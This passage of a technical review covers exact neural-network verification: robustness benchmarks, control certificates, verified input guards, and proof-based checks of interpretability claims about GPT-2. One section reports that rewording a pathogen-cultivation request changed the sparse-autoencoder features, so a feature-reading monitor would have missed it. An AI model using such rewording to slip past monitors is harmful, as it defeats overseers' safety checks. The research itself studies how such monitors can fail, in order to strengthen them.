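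Verifiers can handle some other kinds of change. *FocusBranch* (2026) presents a method that allows a few pixels to change by any amount. This is difficult because a digit image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. The method verified 99.8 percent of its candidate instances for three pixels and 86.6 percent for five, mostly with a half-hour limit.

Two of the 2026 competition's benchmarks are meant to model real changes. One puts a generative network in front of a digit classifier and verifies the classifier on all the slanted versions of a digit that the generator produces from a small region of its inputs. The proof's value therefore depends on how accurately the generator models slanted digits. The other benchmark describes the movement of an indoor camera by the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes along the way. The resulting box also contains many images that no camera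 position produces. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of this benchmark's 100 properties, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

Networks that a verifier can prove robust tend to make more mistakes on unmodified images, especially when they are trained for a larger radius. Of the two CNN-7 networks that sort photographs into ten classes, the one trained for 2/255 classifies 83.54 percent of unmodified images correctly and the one trained for 8/255 only 57.19 percent, while ordinary networks exceed 90 percent. This is probably partly because certified training relies on loose bounds, so the network has to satisfy a stricter condition than robustness itself.

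Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often someone attacks the network. Suppose an ordinary classifier gets 90 percent of unmodified images right and none of the attacked ones. The network trained for 2/255 then makes fewer mistakes than the ordinary classifier if more than about 9 percent of the inputs are attacks. For the network trained for 8/255, the threshold is about 48 percent, which few applications will reach.

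Adversarial training can also lower accuracy. In experiments by Bosman and colleagues, it reduced the accuracy of a residual network that classifies photographs from 88.4 to 66.8 percent. The accuracy of a convolutional network that classifies digits stayed about the same, at 98.8 percent compared with 98.6, so adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy on easy tasks.

### Calibrating cheaper tests

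Researchers still need exact values to find out how far they can trust tests that take less computation. An attack's results do not show how many counterexamples it missed. Tjeng and colleagues could measure how far an attack fell short only because they had computed the true share of vulnerable images.

Many tests that need less computation could be checked in this way. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) lists interval bounds, limits on how fast a network's output can change, and randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a probabilistic guarantee. Marzari et al. (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-Based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, replace some of the safe bounds in a verifier with tighter ones that hold with high probability. Their method gives answers with at least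 99 percent confidence on some competition instances where exact verifiers fail. Researchers can count how often such answers are wrong on instances that a complete verifier can settle.

Exact checks can also be part of a statistical test. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) checks local robustness on a sufficiently large sample of points and derives a probabilistic guarantee for the whole input space. The local checks can be proofs or attacks, but any counterexample an attack misses weakens the result.

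The main objection to calibration is that it uses small networks, while the faster tests are meant for large ones. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably also fail on a small one, where exact verification can expose the failure. But they acknowledge that success on a small network does not guarantee success on a large one. An attack that finds nearly every counterexample on one kind of network can also fail completely on another, as SuperSimple's did on SoundnessBench. A calibration therefore applies only to networks trained in much the same way as those used for it.

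## What exact local verification can contribute to the safety of advanced AI

The robustness studies concern networks that classify digits and small photographs. The models that most worry AI safety researchers are far larger and take text as input, and no complete verifier can verify an entire model of this kind. Exact proofs could still be useful if a system's safety depends on a small component, or if researchers want to check a claim about one part of a large model.

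### Networks inside machines

Most practical uses of exact verification involve small networks whose inputs have a physical meaning. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft supplier, contributed a competition benchmark of three networks that estimate from sensor readings how long a mechanical part will last. Airlines could use these estimates to service parts when they wear out instead of on a fixed schedule. According to Ladner and colleagues, the robustness properties cover changes of 5 to 40 percent in 2 to 16 readings, the monotonicity properties cover shifts of 5 to 20 percent, and others require the estimate to stay in an expected range whenever the readings do. Collins wants such proofs because manufacturers have to convince certification authorities that a trained network has no unintended functions. The leading tools already solve the whole benchmark, so proving these properties is no longer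 the main difficulty for networks of this size (up to 262,000 parameters).

Verifiers are also useful when a property fails, as it did for some job profiles in the Decima scheduler. Wu and colleagues describe a team that used Marabou to check whether a robot navigation system could enter an infinite loop, in which the robot always returns to the same state within k steps. The team found such loops.

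### From one step to every later step

A query about k steps does not cover step k + 1. Control engineers address this with a certificate, a second function that turns a proof about one step into a guarantee for every step.

The quadrotor benchmark uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. If every step from every state in a region lowers V, the quadrotor stays in the region and approaches the target. Each of the 68 properties that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved covers a ring of states in which V lies between two values. But the designers replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them, so the proofs apply to this approximation. The cersyve benchmark uses safety certificates instead. The verifier must show that every state the certificate marks as safe obeys the constraints and is followed by a state also marked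 as safe.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, work through a complete example, a simulated car on a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. A small network reads the new and previous sensor values, s′ and s, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, c(s′, s). Marabou proves one property of the network:

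|c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25 whenever |s′| and |s| are at most 3.25

The rest is arithmetic. Let p, v and w be the car's position, its sideways velocity and the wind speed, with primes for their values one step later. The car moves by p′ − p = v + w′, and the network then changes v to v′ = v + c(s′, s), so

p′ + v′ + w′ = 2p′ − p + c(s′, s)

Replacing the positions on the right with sensor readings changes the sum by at most 0.75, so its absolute value is less than 2. The next position is this sum plus a change in wind of at most 1, so it is within 3 metres of the centre and the car is still on the road. The sensor then reads at most 3.25, and the same argument applies to the following step. Daggitt and colleagues checked this induction in the proof assistant Agda.

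In *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, Daggitt (2026) contrasts this approach with tools that follow a system for a fixed number of steps and slow down rapidly as that number grows.

### Small guards for large systems

The structure of the car proof could carry over to larger AI systems. Its Agda part holds for any controller that meets the condition, so we only have to prove that the network meets it. If a small guard, working correctly, kept a system safe whatever its large model did, it would be enough to verify the guard.

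Casadio, Komendantskaya and others, who designed the competition's sentence-classifier benchmark, suggest that verified classifiers could screen inputs before a more complex language system receives them. One of their two classifiers recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, a question that EU law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. The other concerns medical safety. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies. For each sentence, they generated variants with typos or different wording and drew the smallest box containing the variants' 30-number codes.

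α,β-CROWN found a counterexample on most of these instances, but each counterexample is only a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers only wordings whose codes fall inside the box, and nobody has verified the language model that produces the codes.

Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between the metres or words in which people state a property and the input numbers on which the verifier works. Their tool, Vehicle, translates between the two automatically. In the car example, it converts the limit of 3.25 metres to 0.90625. That translation is a simple formula, but translating a sentence requires another large neural network. The guard's guarantee then depends on the kind of model the guard was supposed to make safe.

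### Checking claims about a model's internals

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network's internal parts do. They often claim that a circuit, a small subset of the components, produces a certain behaviour, and they usually test this on sample inputs with all other components fixed at constant values.

In the small network f, for example, the first neuron alone gives the correct output at (0, 0.5), because the second is inactive there. This one-neuron circuit matches f exactly on a box of radius 0.25 around that point. At radius 0.3 it can be wrong by 0.1, as it is at (0.3, 0.2). A verifier can find this limit, which a test at the centre would miss.

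*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* applies this idea to image classifiers. It joins the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and α,β-CROWN bounds the difference between their outputs. A search algorithm removes components one at a time and keeps each removal if the verifier can still prove that the outputs match. In the experiments, even infinitesimal input changes broke circuits selected by sampling.

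The search does not always find the smallest circuit. Suppose a circuit takes the exclusive-or of three components that output x1, x1 and x2. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the circuit outputs x2. Removing any single component breaks the circuit, but removing both components that output x1 leaves a smaller circuit that still outputs x2.

Researchers studying language models often use a sparse autoencoder as a stand-in for part of a layer. It reconstructs the layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and each feature gets a readable label. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the same features stay active when the input is reworded. They measured the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after rewording, where 1 means identical sets. In the worst layer of GPT-2, a small language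 model from 2019, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the average overlap to 0.27, and rephrasing the whole sentence reduced it to 0.05. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activated features about workplace culture after a synonym change, so a monitor reading those features would have let the request through.

A verifier then bounded the difference between each layer and its stand-in over a set of activations. Both the proven upper bound and the lower bound from attacks grew in later layers, so loose bounds alone do not explain the mismatch. Training the autoencoder with the verifier's sets reduced the proven bound by about 90 percent in one layer, but even then only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in place. This is partly due to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21 percent of the single-synonym edits.

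Proofs would matter most for rare failures, which testing tends to miss. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked an earlier claim that two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer detect repeated names. Letting every input number vary by up to 0.0005, they proved that one head's main target stayed the same in all 60 sentences tested, but could prove this for the other head in only one. They describe this difference as invisible when inspecting single inputs, but the second head had shown the expected pattern in only 36 of the 60 unmodified sentences, so ordinary inspection already gave some warning. The method is incomplete, so a missing proof does not show that the head's target changes.

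### No formula for honesty

A verifier needs an output condition, and nobody knows how to write "the answer is honest" or "the answer is harmless" as inequalities on a model's outputs. The same sentence can be true in one conversation and false in another. Albarghouthi remarks that nobody can define a picture of a cat mathematically, and this applies even more strongly to honesty and harmlessness.

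Safety may depend on narrower conditions that people can write down, as it does for the car. Ordinary code can often enforce the simple ones directly. For example, an if-statement can enforce a payment limit. Verification is therefore most useful where the condition is easy to state but the behaviour is hard to program, which is common in control and less common in conversation.

If interpretability research found an internal feature that reliably indicated deception, a property could refer to that feature. Ladner and Althoff report results suggesting that current features are too unstable for this, and add that even a faithful stand-in may lack a feature for the unsafe behaviour.

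### One prompt and its neighbourhood

Proofs about language models usually cover a small region around the numerical codes of one prompt. Zhang and colleagues calculate that radii of 0.001 to 0.002 reach 3 to 7 percent of the way to the nearest prompt with a different token (a word or part of a word), so such a region contains no other real prompt. Every input in the region also has the same number of tokens, which excludes longer versions of the same request.

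Checking every prompt is impossible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try them all. Complete verifiers avoid this limit in principle because they use the model's weights and can rule out many inputs at once, but they can only check a region of inputs that someone can describe.

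Choosing better regions is the most promising answer. Ladner and Althoff enclose the vectors that encode each word's synonyms, so one region covers many rewordings. Zhang and colleagues enclosed five paraphrases of a sentence and found differences between two attention heads in a small model, although the heads had looked equally stable in the usual small region. Neither kind of region covers an unfamiliar situation, such as a long task in which an agent encounters instructions its developers did not foresee.

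### How far verification of language models reaches

The remaining objection is scale. α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 properties undecided on vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million, and current models are far larger. Researchers have therefore verified parts of language models or accepted weaker guarantees.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) bounds the output of a single attention head along one direction, while GPT-2 small has 144 heads. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) proposes adjustable linear bounds for the products inside attention. Both address the looseness that builds up when a verifier passes bounds through many layers.

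*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead changes the model to make exact answers possible. The method removes GPT-2's normalisation after training and replaces selected attention heads with short programs. A solver then checks a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks on a specified set of 1,280 prompts. For a set this small, running every prompt would also show whether the circuit makes the right decisions.

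| Work | What it verifies | Inputs covered | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers, α,β-CROWN | small classifier behind a language model | boxes of 30 numbers | yes |
| *Towards Verifiable Transformers* | three-connection circuit in a modified GPT-2 | 1,280 prompts | yes, for those prompts |
| Ladner and Althoff | stand-ins for single layers, mainly of GPT-2 | activations around sampled rewordings | no |
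| Zhang and colleagues | attention heads and whole GPT-2 models | small regions around one prompt | no |

The whole-model certificates are weaker than proofs because they rely on a sampled error estimate, which can miss the worst case. Zhang and colleagues approximate the stack of layers by a linear function plus an error term. They have a proven bound on the error but use a tighter estimate from samples, which they double for GPT-2 as a safety margin. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials on two models, which is good evidence for the certificates. On a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1 percent of cases, while attacks showed that at most 90.9 percent could be certified. It took about 45 minutes per sample.

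Ladner and Althoff propose verifying a language model block by block. If each block's possible outputs fit inside the input region already verified for the next block, the separate proofs combine into one for the whole model. The outputs do not fit yet, since at layer 6 of GPT-2 the region they can verify is about five times too small. Retraining the blocks could shrink their output sets, but Ladner and Althoff leave open whether this is possible without making the model less capable.
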